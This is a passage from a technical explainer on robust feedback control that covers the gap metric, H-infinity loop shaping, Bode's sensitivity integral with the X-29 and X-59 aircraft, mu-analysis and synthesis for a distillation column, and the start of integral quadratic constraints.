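Relative error is a poor measure of distance for some plants. Given a constant input, the output of 100/(s + 1) settles, while the output of 100/(s − 1) grows without limit. A set built from a stable nominal model and stable errors can't contain the second plant. But feedback with a gain of 1 turns the two plants into 100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 99), which are nearly identical.

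The *gap metric*, which Zames and Ahmed El-Sakkary introduced to control theory in 1979, corrects for this. It compares two plants by the set of all finite-energy input and output signals that can occur together in each. The gap is the sine of the largest angle between the two sets, so it runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.02 for the pair above and at least 0.89 for Åström and Murray's two plants, 100/(s + 1) with and without two extra lags, which have nearly identical step responses.

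Every stabilizing controller has a margin b and stabilizes all plants whose gap from the nominal model is below b. Feedback with a gain of 1 around 100/(s + 1) has b = 0.71, so it is guaranteed to stabilize 100/(s − 1). The guarantee does not cover the plant with the extra lags, which this feedback fails to stabilize.

*H-infinity loop shaping*, which Duncan McFarlane and Keith Glover developed around 1990, maximizes this margin. The engineer first uses weights to give |L| a classical shape, high at low frequencies and low at high ones. The optimization then mostly adjusts the response near the frequency where |L| passes through 1, which determines the margins. The engineer has fewer weights to guess, and a formula gives the best γ without bisection. Richard Hyde, Glover and G. T. Shanks reported in 1995 that a controller of this kind had flown on a jet capable of vertical take-off. A later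 design for a ship's radar tracker needed no retuning from one installation to the next.

### Where the guarantee fails

Setting the weight too low is the most direct way to lose the guarantee. Suppose the table's designer believes the delay is at most 0.05 seconds. The test then certifies every k below 20, so k = 18 looks safe. If the delay is actually 0.1 seconds, the limit is 15.7, and at k = 18 the table oscillates with growing amplitude. The calculation cannot reveal the mistake, because the delay enters it only through W.

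Conservatism sometimes compensates for such mistakes. The crude weight W = 0.1s certifies gains only up to k = 10, where the loop stays stable even if the true delay is 57 percent longer than assumed. Raising k to 14.8 requires the exact description of the error, and the loop then tolerates a delay only 6 percent longer. Reducing conservatism thus also removes unplanned slack that might have saved the design. This slack is unreliable, since its size depends on which error occurs. If the table also has a resonance at 50 rad/s with 1 percent damping, the relative error there is 50, while W allows 5. Even without delay, the loop is then stable only for k below 1, a tenth of the certified limit. The resonance is about 1 rad/s wide, so a test at widely spaced frequencies could miss it.

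*Saturation* breaks the guarantee in another way. A motor has a maximum torque and a rudder a maximum angle, but a linear controller's command doubles whenever the error doubles. For example, the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u with u = −5x forms a stable linear loop, in which x decays as e^(−4t). But if the actuator limits u to between −1 and 1, a disturbance that takes x to 1.1 leaves dx/dt at 0.1 even at full effort, so x keeps growing. A weight on u makes large commands less likely but doesn't rule them out, because in a linear system a large enough disturbance always produces one. The missing effort can be treated as a model error of up to 100 percent, which would require |T| below 1 at every frequency. No controller for an unstable plant achieves that, and the test correctly fails them all here, because none could bring x back from 1.1 with this actuator.

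The guarantee also assumes that the controller is exact. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, examined published examples of optimal and robust designs, including H-infinity ones, and found that tiny changes to the controllers' coefficients made the loops unstable. Rounding in a computer and the tolerances of electronic parts introduce such changes in real controllers. In their first example, the controller was designed to maximize the factor by which the gain of the plant (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2) could increase. The loop stayed stable when the gain increased by a factor of up to 3.5, but became unstable when the gain decreased by 0.08 percent.

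Pertti Mäkilä objected that the problem was well known, that the examples were poor, and that a different optimization criterion or a different implementation would fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya rejected all four points in the same exchange, *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio (2007) reworked the continuous-time examples and found two separate causes for the alarming numbers.

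Part of the fragility came from the way Keel and Bhattacharyya had measured it. They treated the controller's coefficients as a vector and divided the norm of the smallest destabilizing change by the norm of that vector. For a magnetic suspension controller, this gave a tolerance of 1.45 × 10⁻¹³ percent, because the destabilizing change was 1,179 and the coefficients range up to about 8 × 10¹⁷. But nearly all of that change fell on a coefficient of 1,468, which had to move by 80 percent. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary by the same percentage, the controller tolerated 6.58 percent.

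The first example remained fragile by their measure, at 0.04 percent. Mäkilä had found a numerical inaccuracy in its published controller, but the corrected version tolerated only a 0.14 percent change in its coefficients. The fragility comes from the criterion, which pushes the curve of L away from −1 on the side that limits gain increases. For this plant and controller, the curve must wind twice round −1, and pushing it away on that side brings it close to −1 on the other. Minimizing the peak of |S| instead keeps the curve away from −1 in every direction. The resulting H-infinity controller tolerates a 50 percent rise or a 25 percent fall in gain, and a 14.2 percent change in its coefficients.

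Moreira and Basilio conclude that bad criteria and weights, not H-infinity optimization, caused the fragility. The examples support this conclusion but also the original warning, because the optimizer sacrificed a margin that its criterion left out, much as LQG did in 1978. For a loop with one input and one output, the remedy is simple in principle. Since L = PC, a relative error in the controller has the same effect as an equal relative error in the plant. A designer can therefore add the controller's tolerances to W, including at low frequencies, where a weight such as 0.1s allows almost no error.

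## The Bode integral and the limits of robustness

Moreira and Basilio fixed a fragile design by optimizing it for a better criterion. That works only if a better controller exists, and some plants have none because of a conservation law for the sensitivity S, which Hendrik Bode published in 1945 in his work on feedback amplifiers.

### The integral

A plant has an unstable *pole* at p if, left alone, it has a motion that grows as e^(pt). The plant 100/(s − 1), for example, has one at p = 1. If the closed loop is stable, then

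∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable poles of L).

The logarithm of the sensitivity magnitude is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If neither the plant nor the controller has unstable poles, the areas below and above zero cancel exactly. Each unstable pole adds a surplus of amplification that depends only on the pole's growth rate, even if the pole also oscillates. A new controller can move the amplification to other frequencies, but it can't reduce the net area. Engineers call this the *waterbed effect*. Stein (2003), the printed text of a 1989 lecture called *Respect the Unstable*, compares the designer to a ditch digger, who has to pile the dirt somewhere.

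The proof extends S to complex s with positive real part. By Cauchy's theorem, the integral of ln S around a closed path is zero unless the path encloses a point where ln S is infinite. The path runs along the frequency axis and returns on a huge semicircle, which contributes nothing if L falls off fast enough. The only such points inside the path are the unstable poles, where L is infinite and S is therefore zero, and each contributes π times its value.

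"Fast enough" means faster than 1/ω, and the nominal cruise control loop does not meet this condition. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives an extra term of −πK/2 in the integral for loops in which L falls off as K/ω. The car has K = 0.99, so its integral is −1.56, and in this model |S| stays below 1 and feedback attenuates disturbances at every frequency. Adding an engine delay of 0.2 seconds brings the integral back to zero, and |S| then peaks at 1.2. Attenuation at every frequency, like the LQR margins, depends on a slow fall-off in L that no physical loop has.

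Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, in *What's New is What's Old*, show the tradeoff on a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite. They tripled the controller's bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which it acts, from half to one and a half times the baseline. The faster controller removed slow friction torques better, but the peak of |S| rose from 1.34 to 3.29 and the phase margin fell from 61 to 26 degrees. Disturbances between 1 and 2 rad/s were considerably larger. They conclude that a satellite may point most accurately with a bandwidth well below the highest that the usual margins allow.

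### Why finite bandwidth makes this a limit

The integral runs over all frequencies, so in principle a designer could spread the amplification so thinly that it did no harm. If the plant has an unstable pole at 6 rad/s, the surplus is 6π, or 18.8. With |S| at 1.01, the designer would have to spread that surplus over a band 1,900 rad/s wide, and throughout the band the curve of L would have to follow a circle around −1 almost exactly. Stein objects that no physical loop is predictable over such a range. He defines the *available bandwidth* Ωa as the highest frequency up to which L stays close to its design. Above Ωa, engineers know only that L falls toward zero, so S is near 1 there and adds almost nothing to the integral. Nearly all the amplification therefore has to occur below Ωa.

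Stein turned this into an estimate of the peak of |S|, called Ms. He assumed an idealized shape in which |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω1, where good performance ends, stays flat at Ms up to Ωa, and equals 1 above that. A flat top is the best choice, because a dip anywhere in it would raise the rest. The two parts of the integral are

∫₀^Ω1 ln(Ms ω/Ω1) dω = Ω1 (ln Ms − 1) and (Ωa − Ω1) ln Ms.

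Their sum, Ωa ln Ms − Ω1, must equal πp, which gives

Ms = exp((πp + Ω1)/Ωa).

The term πp comes from the need to stabilize the plant, and Ω1 comes from the performance requirement. Both matter only relative to the available bandwidth.

Balancing a stick on a hand is a simple example. A stick with its mass at the top has an unstable pole at √(g/length), and Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 rad/s. If we take 12 rad/s and require only stability, Ms is 2.3 for a one-metre stick, 4.5 for 30 cm and 13 for 10 cm. For the 10 cm stick, L has to pass within 0.08 of the critical point, and a slight hesitation is enough to make the stick fall.

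### The X-29

The X-29 was an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers put the centre of lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which made it efficient at supersonic speed but unstable in pitch at subsonic speed. Its unstable pole reached 6 rad/s in subsonic flight, so a small pitch error doubled every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

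With p = 6, Ω1 = 3 and Ωa = 40 rad/s,

Ms = exp((18.85 + 3)/40) = 1.73.

L then stays at least 1/1.73 = 0.58 from the critical point. By the same geometry that gave LQR its 60 degrees, this distance guarantees a phase margin of 2 arcsin(0.29), or 34 degrees. The military specification required 45 degrees, which is guaranteed only if Ms is below 1.31. Even if the designers had asked only for stability, with Ω1 = 0, Ms would have been 1.60 and the guaranteed phase margin 36 degrees. The specification also required a gain margin of 6 decibels, which any Ms below 2 guarantees for increases in gain.

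Several teams used modern optimization methods to design a controller for the X-29, but none found an acceptable one. Stein, quoted by Grauer, recalls that they argued for years over what one team or another was doing wrong, when a short calculation with Bode's integral would have shown that the aircraft was marginal. It flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification. The two X-29s made 374 flights without an accident before their retirement in 1992.

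The formula gives only a lower bound, so a peak of 1.73 does not prove that the phase margin is below 45 degrees. Grauer, a NASA engineer, rebuilt six detailed linear models of the X-29, covering the main digital control system and the analog backup at three speeds. The table compares them with Stein's formula, again using Ω1 = 3 and Ωa = 40.

| Mach number | Control system | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Ms from the formula | Ms in the model | Phase margin |
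|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | digital | 1.51 | 1.21 | 1.3 | 49° |
| 0.26 | backup | 1.52 | 1.21 | 1.3 | 46° |
| 0.70 | digital | 2.86 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 45° |
| 0.70 | backup | 3.05 | 1.37 | 1.7 | 39° |
| 0.90 | digital | 5.12 | 1.61 | 2.7 | 35° |
| 0.90 | backup | 5.18 | 1.62 | 2.0 | 35° |

The formula predicts the trend correctly but underestimates the peak in every row. At Mach 0.70 the digital system had 45 degrees of phase margin, although its peak was 1.8. At Mach 0.90 its Nyquist curve came within 0.37 of the critical point, so the aircraft was less robust than Stein had estimated.

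Grauer also corrects Stein's explanation of the 40 rad/s limit. Stein attributed it to fuselage bending and the flight computer's sampling rate, and he treated available bandwidth as a hardware property that no controller could change. But NASA's documents list the first structural vibrations at about 70 rad/s, and the computer was fast enough. The limit came from the control law combined with the actuators, which began to lag at about 20 rad/s. In one of the backup models, the effective bandwidth was about 25 rad/s with the basic controller. Sensors and filters reduced it to 16 rad/s, and a *lead network*, a filter that advances the phase, raised it to 40 rad/s. The integral was 3.05π in all three cases, as Bode's theorem requires.

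The identity is exact, but one of the numbers in Stein's estimate depends partly on the controller that the estimate is meant to evaluate in advance. Grauer thinks an engineer at the concept stage would have used the actuator's 20 rad/s and been too pessimistic, yet his own fit to the peaks of all six models gives 21 rad/s.

### The X-59

The X-59, which NASA and Lockheed Martin built to fly supersonically with a quieter boom, is unstable in pitch. As the simulations became more detailed, engineers found that the aircraft could hardly meet the usual military margins in parts of its flight envelope. Those margins are meant to cover an aircraft's whole service life, so the team worked out lower requirements for this aircraft and its research mission.

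Grauer examined 203 linearized flight conditions in the least stable configuration. The worst unstable pole, at about 3.1 rad/s, was half as fast as the X-29's, but the structure also began to vibrate at roughly half the frequency, about 33 rad/s. This left no room for the lead network that had helped the X-29. A guess based on the hardware, with an available bandwidth of 25 rad/s and an Ω1 between 1 and 10, gives an Ms between 1.5 and 2.2 for the worst pole. Grauer's fit to the 203 models gives about 2.7. The margins computed directly from the models were still acceptable, with phase margins mostly between 30 and 45 degrees. He concludes that Stein's estimate is useful for insight but too imprecise for design, and that engineers should keep relying on detailed models, direct calculation of margins and random simulation.

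The X-59 made a cautious first flight on 28 October 2025, at 230 mph and up to 12,000 feet, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026). Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) reports that it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet on 12 June 2026, close to the design point that Grauer had analysed. By late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53, according to Ryan's *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (2026). None of these reports mentions a control problem, which is some evidence for the lower requirements. But flights without reported problems don't show how much margin remained, and the aircraft had not yet reached Mach 1.7 or 60,000 feet, the limits of the models.

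### When the bandwidth shrinks

Available bandwidth also depends on the size of the signal. A control surface that can move at 60 degrees per second can follow a 6-degree oscillation up to 10 rad/s, but a 20-degree oscillation only up to 3 rad/s. If a violent manoeuvre halved the X-29's available bandwidth of 40 rad/s, the estimate of Ms would rise from 1.73 to 3.0. Rate limits contributed to the crash of a prototype of the Saab Gripen, another unstable aircraft, on landing in February 1989. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons, and it took another redesign to fix the problem. Stein notes that designing for a lower bandwidth helps but raises sensitivity.

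Stein's other case is Chernobyl. At low power, more steam in the reactor strengthened the reaction, which produced more steam. The operating rules therefore forbade sustained running below 700 megawatts of heat, but on the night of the accident the operators held the reactor at 200 and switched off automatic shutdown circuits. When their test cut the steam to a turbine, the controller drove in its available control rods at full speed, but the power still rose out of control. From the recorded power, Stein estimates an unstable pole of 1.5 to 2 rad/s. He calls his account very simplified, and it omits an important cause of the accident, the rods' graphite ends, which briefly strengthened the reaction as they entered.

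### "Robust yet fragile"

From 1999, Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson extended the idea of a tradeoff beyond feedback loops. They argued that engineering and evolution tend to produce systems that are "robust yet fragile", meaning very tolerant of the disturbances that shaped them and very sensitive to rare or new ones. Their standard example is a model forest in which sparks fall mostly in one corner. The firebreak layout that saves the most trees on average has many breaks where sparks are common and few elsewhere. This forest supports far more trees than random planting could, but a rare spark where there are few breaks burns a huge area, and a change in the pattern of sparks can be disastrous.

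Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer replied in 2002 that the risk of huge fires depends on what the planner maximizes. Giving extra weight to large losses lowers the average yield somewhat but makes very large fires much rarer. This is a good objection to the claim that optimization inevitably produces fragility, and the LQG and H-infinity examples support it, since a different criterion removed much of their fragility. For a linear feedback loop, though, Bode's integral sets a limit that applies whatever the criterion. A cautious designer can flatten the peak of |S| but can't change the integral. Nobody has proved a comparable law for forests, organisms or economies, so the general thesis is plausible but only partly proved.

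### What only a different plant can change

According to Stein's formula, the X-29 would have needed an available bandwidth of 82 rad/s, about twice the 40 rad/s it had, to guarantee a 45-degree phase margin. Alternatively, with 40 rad/s, its unstable pole would have had to be below 2.5 rad/s. Either change would have meant building a different aircraft. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

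For some plants, even unlimited bandwidth would not help. Keel and Bhattacharyya's first example, (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2), has an unstable pole at 2 and a *zero*, a value of s where the transfer function equals 0, at 1. For such plants, Emami-Naeini and de Roover give a version of the integral that weights higher frequencies less and less, so spreading the amplification upwards no longer works. The weighted average of ln|S| must equal ln|(p + z)/(p − z)|, where p is the unstable pole and z is the zero. Here that is ln 3, so under every stabilizing controller |S| must reach at least 3 at some frequency, and L must come within a distance of 1/3 of the critical point. A peak of 3 guarantees exactly the same gain margins as Moreira and Basilio's H-infinity controller. An engineer who needs L to stay farther from −1 has to change the plant, perhaps by moving a sensor or adding an actuator.

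## Structured uncertainty and mu-synthesis

A controller may fail the small-gain test and still work on the plant as built, because the test rejects a controller if any error of the allowed size would destabilize the loop, including errors that the plant cannot have. Suppose a chemical plant has two valves, and each may deliver 20 percent more or less than the controller commands. An engineer who lumps both errors into one block and bounds only its overall size also allows for errors in which a command to one valve moves the other. Valves on separate pipes don't do that, but a controller may fail the test because of such errors. *Structured uncertainty* represents each error separately, in its own place and with its own bound. The structured singular value, written μ, extends the small-gain test to this case.

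### Pulling out the unknowns

The method begins by splitting every uncertain component into a known part and a box with unknown contents. Take the lightly damped spring from the small-gain section, together with the controller u = −2 dy/dt, which raises its damping from 0.2 to 2.2. If the stiffness may be wrong by a fraction r in either direction, it is 100(1 + rδ), with δ somewhere between −1 and 1. The equation of motion then becomes

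d²y/dt² + 2.2 dy/dt + 100y = −p, where p = δz and z = 100ry.

The signal z enters the box and p comes out. The rest of the system is known and gives z = Mp, where M = −100r/(s² + 2.2s + 100).

The same procedure works for a diagram with many uncertain components. The engineer cuts the wires on both sides of each one, collects the signals entering these components in a vector z and the signals leaving them in a vector p, and calculates the matrix M that maps p to z through the known parts of the diagram. The uncertain components together form a matrix Δ that maps z back to p. Since each component receives only its own input, Δ has the components along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Packard and Doyle (1993) point out in *The Complex Structured Singular Value* that these zeros come from the layout of the diagram, so they appear even if the engineer knows nothing about the inside of any component.

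A box may contain a single number such as δ, which is repeated along the diagonal if the coefficient appears several times in the equations. It may also be a *full block*, which represents unmodeled dynamics with any number of inputs and outputs.

### The structured singular value

The loop can sustain an oscillation if some nonzero signal satisfies z = MΔz, which means that the matrix I − MΔ is singular. The definition of μ follows from this:

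μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the given structure that makes I − MΔ singular).

The size of Δ is the gain of its largest block, and μ is 0 if no Δ of that structure makes the matrix singular. If μ is 5 at some frequency, an error one fifth as large as the engineer assumed can destabilize the loop. M varies with frequency, so engineers plot μ against frequency. If the nominal loop is stable and the weights scale every block to a gain of at most 1, the loop is robustly stable exactly when the peak of this plot is below 1.

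As an example, let M have zeros on its diagonal and off-diagonal entries of 10 and 0.1, so that

z₁ = 10p₂ and z₂ = 0.1p₁.

The largest factor by which M can stretch a vector is 10, so the unstructured test guarantees stability only for errors smaller than 0.1. The error that sets this limit multiplies z₁ by 0.1 and feeds the result back as p₂, which M then multiplies by 10, returning the signal to its original size. But if the two errors belong to separate components, then p₁ = δ₁z₁ and p₂ = δ₂z₂, and neither error feeds z₁ into p₂. A signal must pass through both errors and both entries of M before it returns, which multiplies it by 10 × 0.1 × δ₁δ₂ = δ₁δ₂. This product can reach 1 only if at least one of the errors has size 1 or more. Therefore μ = 1, and the loop tolerates errors ten times as large as the unstructured test allows.

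### Bounds from above and below

No formula gives μ in general, so software computes upper and lower bounds on it. The upper bound comes from rescaling the signals. In the example, if the engineer measures z₁ and p₁ in a unit ten times as large, both entries of M become 1 and its gain falls from 10 to 1, which removes the tenfold loss. The error δ₁ is the ratio of p₁ to z₁, so it stays the same, and so does μ. In this method, called *D-scaling*, engineers replace M with DMD⁻¹, where D is a matrix of scale factors that leaves every allowed Δ unchanged, and search for the D that makes the gain smallest. The search is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a false minimum. Since μ can't exceed the gain of DMD⁻¹ for any such D, a gain below 1 proves robust stability.

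The lower bound comes from a search for a destabilizing error. For complex blocks, which represent unmodeled dynamics, the search only needs to cover full-size errors that differ in phase and direction. In the example, δ₁ = δ₂ = 1 makes I − MΔ singular, so the lower bound is 1 and the two bounds meet. The search can stop at a local maximum, and Packard and Doyle report that their algorithm sometimes fails to converge. But any destabilizing error it finds defines a specific plant that the engineer can simulate.

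The best scaling gives μ exactly if Δ consists of at most three full complex blocks. Packard and Doyle describe a matrix with four blocks for which μ is about 0.873 and the upper bound is 1, so the test guarantees stability only for errors smaller than 1, although the true limit is about 1.15. If Δ contains repeated scalars, the upper bound can come close to 2.41 when μ is 1. The gap has been smaller in practice, and engineers at Honeywell routinely found the upper and lower bounds on μ within a few percent of each other before anyone had proved that they should be close.

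### Performance as one more block

A column or an aircraft should not only remain stable but also keep its errors small for every plant in the uncertainty set, a property called *robust performance*. Let d be the outside signals and e the errors, both weighted so that the requirement is a gain from d to e below 1. Because the small-gain test is exact for a single full block, the gain is below 1 exactly when the loop would remain stable with e fed back into d through any stable block with a gain of at most 1. This block does not represent any part of the plant, but adding it to Δ turns the performance question into a stability question. The test is again that μ must be below 1, now for the larger Δ.

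With one input and one output, the larger problem has a simple answer:

μ = |W₁S| + |WT|,

where W₁ is the performance weight and W the error bound. A value below 1 means that |S| stays below 1/|W₁| for every allowed model error.

The formula explains why classical designers rarely worried about robust performance. If a single loop passes the nominal performance and robust stability tests separately, each term is below 1, so μ is below 2. Passing both tests does not guarantee this bound for plants with several inputs.

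### A distillation column

*Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) uses a distillation column to show how severe this problem can be. The column boils a mixture and separates it into a top product and a bottom product, each 99 percent pure. The controller adjusts the *reflux* (the liquid returned at the top) and the *boilup* (the vapour sent up from the bottom). Raising both together makes both products only slightly purer. Changing the difference between them alters how much product leaves at each end, and the column's strongest response is 142 times its weakest.

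The natural controller inverts the model, so that each composition follows its own set point. To raise the top composition by one unit without changing the bottom one, it must eventually add 39.9 units of reflux and 39.4 of boilup, a difference of 0.5. If the reflux changes by 20 percent more than commanded and the boilup by 20 percent less, the column gets 47.9 and 31.5 units, and the difference is 16.4 instead of 0.5. In the simulation, both compositions rose to about 6 before the controller brought the top back to 1 and the bottom to 0.

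Skogestad and colleagues calculated μ for several designs, assuming an input error that is 20 percent at low frequencies and grows at high frequencies. A design passes if its μ is below 1.

| Inputs | Controller | Nominal performance | Robust stability | Robust performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux and boilup | Inverts the model | 0.50 | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| Reflux and boilup | Two separate loops | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
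| Reflux and boilup | μ-synthesis | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Top product flow and boilup | Inverts the model | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The inverting controller passes the first two tests by a factor of almost two and fails the third badly. A μ of 5.78 means that errors about a sixth of the assumed size can make the weighted error 5.78 times its limit. The last row shows the same type of controller on the same column, but it adjusts the flow of top product directly, so an error in the boilup no longer disturbs the balance between the two products. As with the unstable aircraft, the improvement came from changing the plant, and a better controller could not have achieved it.

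The structure of Δ matters most in that last row. Lumping the two input errors together raises μ from 0.97 to about 4.1, because the lumped set includes errors in which a boilup command changes the product flow. An engineer who used the lumped test would have rejected a good design. For the column with reflux and boilup, lumping happens to make no difference.

A wrong structure can also make a bad design look good. When Skogestad and colleagues moved the 20 percent error from the column's inputs to its outputs, μ for the inverting controller fell from 5.78 to 0.96. Both calculations are correct, but only the input error describes the valves. Leaving out a block is just as risky. Adding a 35 percent uncertainty in how fast each composition responds raised the same controller's robust stability value from 0.53 to 4.77. But adding blocks indiscriminately can allow for errors that never occur.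 If the model's four gains could vary independently, errors of 0.7 percent would be enough to make it singular, and no controller could then set the two compositions separately. This never happens in a real column because its gains vary together. Structured uncertainty thus gives a sharper test, but it requires the engineer to state where the errors enter and which of them are independent, as well as how large they are.

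### D–K iteration

The controller in the third row of the table comes from *μ-synthesis*, the search for a controller K that makes the peak of μ as small as possible. The usual method, *D–K iteration*, works with the upper bound and alternates between the scaling and the controller:

1. Set D = 1 and design K by H-infinity synthesis for the plant with all its error and performance weights.
2. Hold K fixed, calculate M at many frequencies, and find the best D at each one.
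3. Fit a stable transfer function with a stable inverse to these values of D.
4. Build the fitted D and D⁻¹ into the generalised plant, hold them fixed, and design a new K by H-infinity synthesis.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the peak no longer falls.

Every fitted D adds states to the generalised plant and therefore to the controller. Skogestad and colleagues obtained a controller of very high order and then reduced it to six states.

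Apart from errors in the fit, no step can make the bound worse, but the iteration may not find the best controller. Suppose that a design has one free number q, and that M has zeros on its diagonal and off-diagonal entries 10 − q and 0.1 + q. With D = 1, the best choice of q minimizes the larger entry, which gives q = 4.95 and makes both entries 5.05. Because the entries are equal, no change of units helps, and the iteration stops at μ = 5.05. But q = 0 gives the matrix of the earlier example, with μ = 1, and q = 10 gives μ = 0. The iteration stops early because it changes only one of q and D at a time, and lowering the bound here requires changing both together.

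Each half of the problem is convex, but the joint problem is not. In a small synthesis problem by Packard and Doyle, a design can bring the bound below 1 only if two scale factors satisfy z₁ + z₂ > 2 and 1/z₁ + 1/z₂ > 200. The pairs (0.001, 3) and (3, 0.001) both satisfy these conditions. Any continuous path between them crosses z₁ = z₂, where the shared value would have to be both above 1 and below 0.01. Packard and Doyle knew of no convex method for the joint problem and called the theoretical basis of μ-synthesis much weaker than that of μ-analysis.

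The method still produces good controllers. In *Two-degree-of-freedom controller design for an ill-conditioned distillation process using µ-synthesis*, Lundström, Skogestad and Doyle (1999) met every objective of a benchmark problem for a distillation column. Failure to converge to the optimum reduces performance but does not compromise safety, because the engineer can check any final controller with the upper bound. Skogestad and colleagues expected that engineers would rarely install the μ-optimal controller unchanged. They valued it more as an estimate of the best performance any linear controller could achieve, which engineers could use to judge a simpler one.

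### Real parameters and missed peaks

A complex block can shift the phase of a signal, which suits unmodeled dynamics but not a stiffness. The spring with added damping is stable for any positive stiffness, so the true limit on r is 1. But if δ may be complex, the peak of μ is 4.57r, and the test guarantees stability only for stiffness errors up to 22 percent. Restricting δ to real numbers recovers the true limit, but *real μ* can jump when M changes slightly.

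Take the same spring without the controller, and let its damping be 0.2(1 − δ). Here

M = 0.2s/(s² + 0.2s + 100).

At 10 rad/s, M equals 1. The error δ = 1 removes all the damping, so the spring oscillates forever, and μ is 1. At every other positive frequency, M has an imaginary part, so no real δ can make 1 − Mδ equal zero, and μ is 0. The plot of μ is therefore a single spike of zero width. A computer that checks a grid of frequencies will almost certainly miss the spike and show that the spring tolerates any loss of damping. Engineers often add a small complex error to each real one, which gives the spike some width but makes the result slightly conservative.

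A coarse grid can miss peaks even when μ is continuous. If δ may be complex, μ for this spring is 1 at 10 rad/s but only 0.19 at 9.5 and 0.20 at 10.5. An engineer who checked only those last two frequencies would conclude that the spring tolerates errors five times as large as it does. Packard and Doyle give a test that needs no grid because it treats frequency as another unknown block. Using the same scaling at all frequencies makes the test's computable upper bound more conservative, but it also extends the guarantee to errors that vary with time, which the next section covers.

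### Why exact computation is hard

Braatz, Young and colleagues (1994) proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* that calculating μ is NP-hard if some or all of the errors are real. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The proof starts from the known hard problem of maximizing a quadratic function with many local peaks when each variable must stay between two limits. Braatz and colleagues turn each variable into a real error and the function into the gain from an input to an output. The function can then reach k exactly when μ is at least k, and the translated problem needs less than four times as many numbers as the original.

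Unless P equals NP, then, no algorithm calculates μ exactly in polynomial time for every such plant. Adding complex blocks for unmodeled dynamics doesn't remove the difficulty. Fu's *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* extends the hardness result to approximate values of real μ. These results concern the worst plants, though, and NP-hardness alone does not imply that the running time must grow exponentially.

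Braatz and colleagues stress that practical algorithms are still possible. *Branch and bound*, for example, divides the range of each error into pieces, computes upper and lower bounds on μ for each piece, and discards the pieces that can't contain the worst case. *Parallel Branch and Bound Algorithm for Computing Maximal Structured Singular Value* (2008) uses this method to find the peak of μ, and saves much of the computation by treating the frequencies together instead of bounding μ tightly at each one. Some special cases are easy, such as when M has rank one, which happens when every error acts through the same single signal. For this case, *Exact Solution for the Rank-One Structured Singular Value* (2023) gives the exact μ for repeated complex blocks. In its tests, the computing time grew as the 1.28th power of the problem's size, while the time for the usual upper bound, which was within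 5 percent of the exact value, grew as the 2.83rd power.

However hard the bounds are to compute, an upper bound below 1 is still a proof, and a lower bound above 1 is still a counterexample. If 1 lies between the bounds, the engineer doesn't know whether the design is safe and has to treat it as unproved. *A novel iterative method to approximate structured singular values* (2016) notes that the bounds are often far apart.

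Most recent work computes bounds on μ rather than μ itself. *dkpy* (2025), a Python package for structured uncertainty, uses the D-scaling bound. *A μ-Analysis and Synthesis Framework for Partial Integral Equations using IQCs* (2025) extends the theory to systems whose state varies over space as well as time. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025) estimates a lower bound by repeatedly passing a signal through the system and computing the next signal from the response. This can uncover a dangerous error that the engineer hadn't thought of, but a low estimate doesn't prove that the system is robust, because the search may have missed the worst error.

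Two studies from 2025 apply μ to a drone that takes off on vertical rotors and then flies on wings. *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) covers changes in airspeed and partial actuator failures. The controllers passed at most design points, but μ exceeded 1 at several, including two each for pitch and yaw. *An Active Fault-Tolerant Online Control Allocation Scheme for a Dual-System UAV* (2025) reports peaks of around 0.00001 with up to four failed rotors and control surfaces, and presents them as evidence of a large stability margin. Taken literally, a peak of 0.00001 means the loop would tolerate errors 100,000 times as large as the modeled ones, although an actuator can't lose more than all of its effect. A value that small may only mean that the modeled errors barely enter the loop being tested. An engineer should check where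 the error blocks are before relying on such a margin, because the distillation column's μ fell from 5.78 to 0.96 when the same error moved to the other side of the plant.

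## Integral quadratic constraints

The μ test assumes that every error is a linear system or a fixed number. Saturating actuators, neural networks and gains that drift while the machine runs are neither. *Integral quadratic constraints* extend the method to such components. The engineer finds an inequality that the component's input and output signals always satisfy, then proves that the loop is stable for any component that satisfies it. Megretski and Rantzer named the method and gave its general theorem in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (1997). Lessard, Recht and Packard explain in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2014) that the analysis replaces the difficult component with the inequality it satisfies, so whatever one proves also holds for the original system.

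### The constraint and the theorem

As in the previous section, z is the signal that enters the awkward component Δ, p is the signal that leaves it, and the rest of the loop is linear, with z = Mp. M must now be stable. Let ẑ and p̂ be the Fourier transforms of the two signals, which split them into sine waves. Δ satisfies an integral quadratic constraint if

∫ ( a|ẑ|² + 2 Re(b ẑ*p̂) + c|p̂|² ) dω ≥ 0

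for every input z of finite energy. The coefficients a, b and c may depend on frequency. Together they form the *multiplier*, which expresses what the engineer knows about Δ. (With several signals they become matrices.)

If Δ is causal and has finite gain, the theorem guarantees a stable loop under three conditions:

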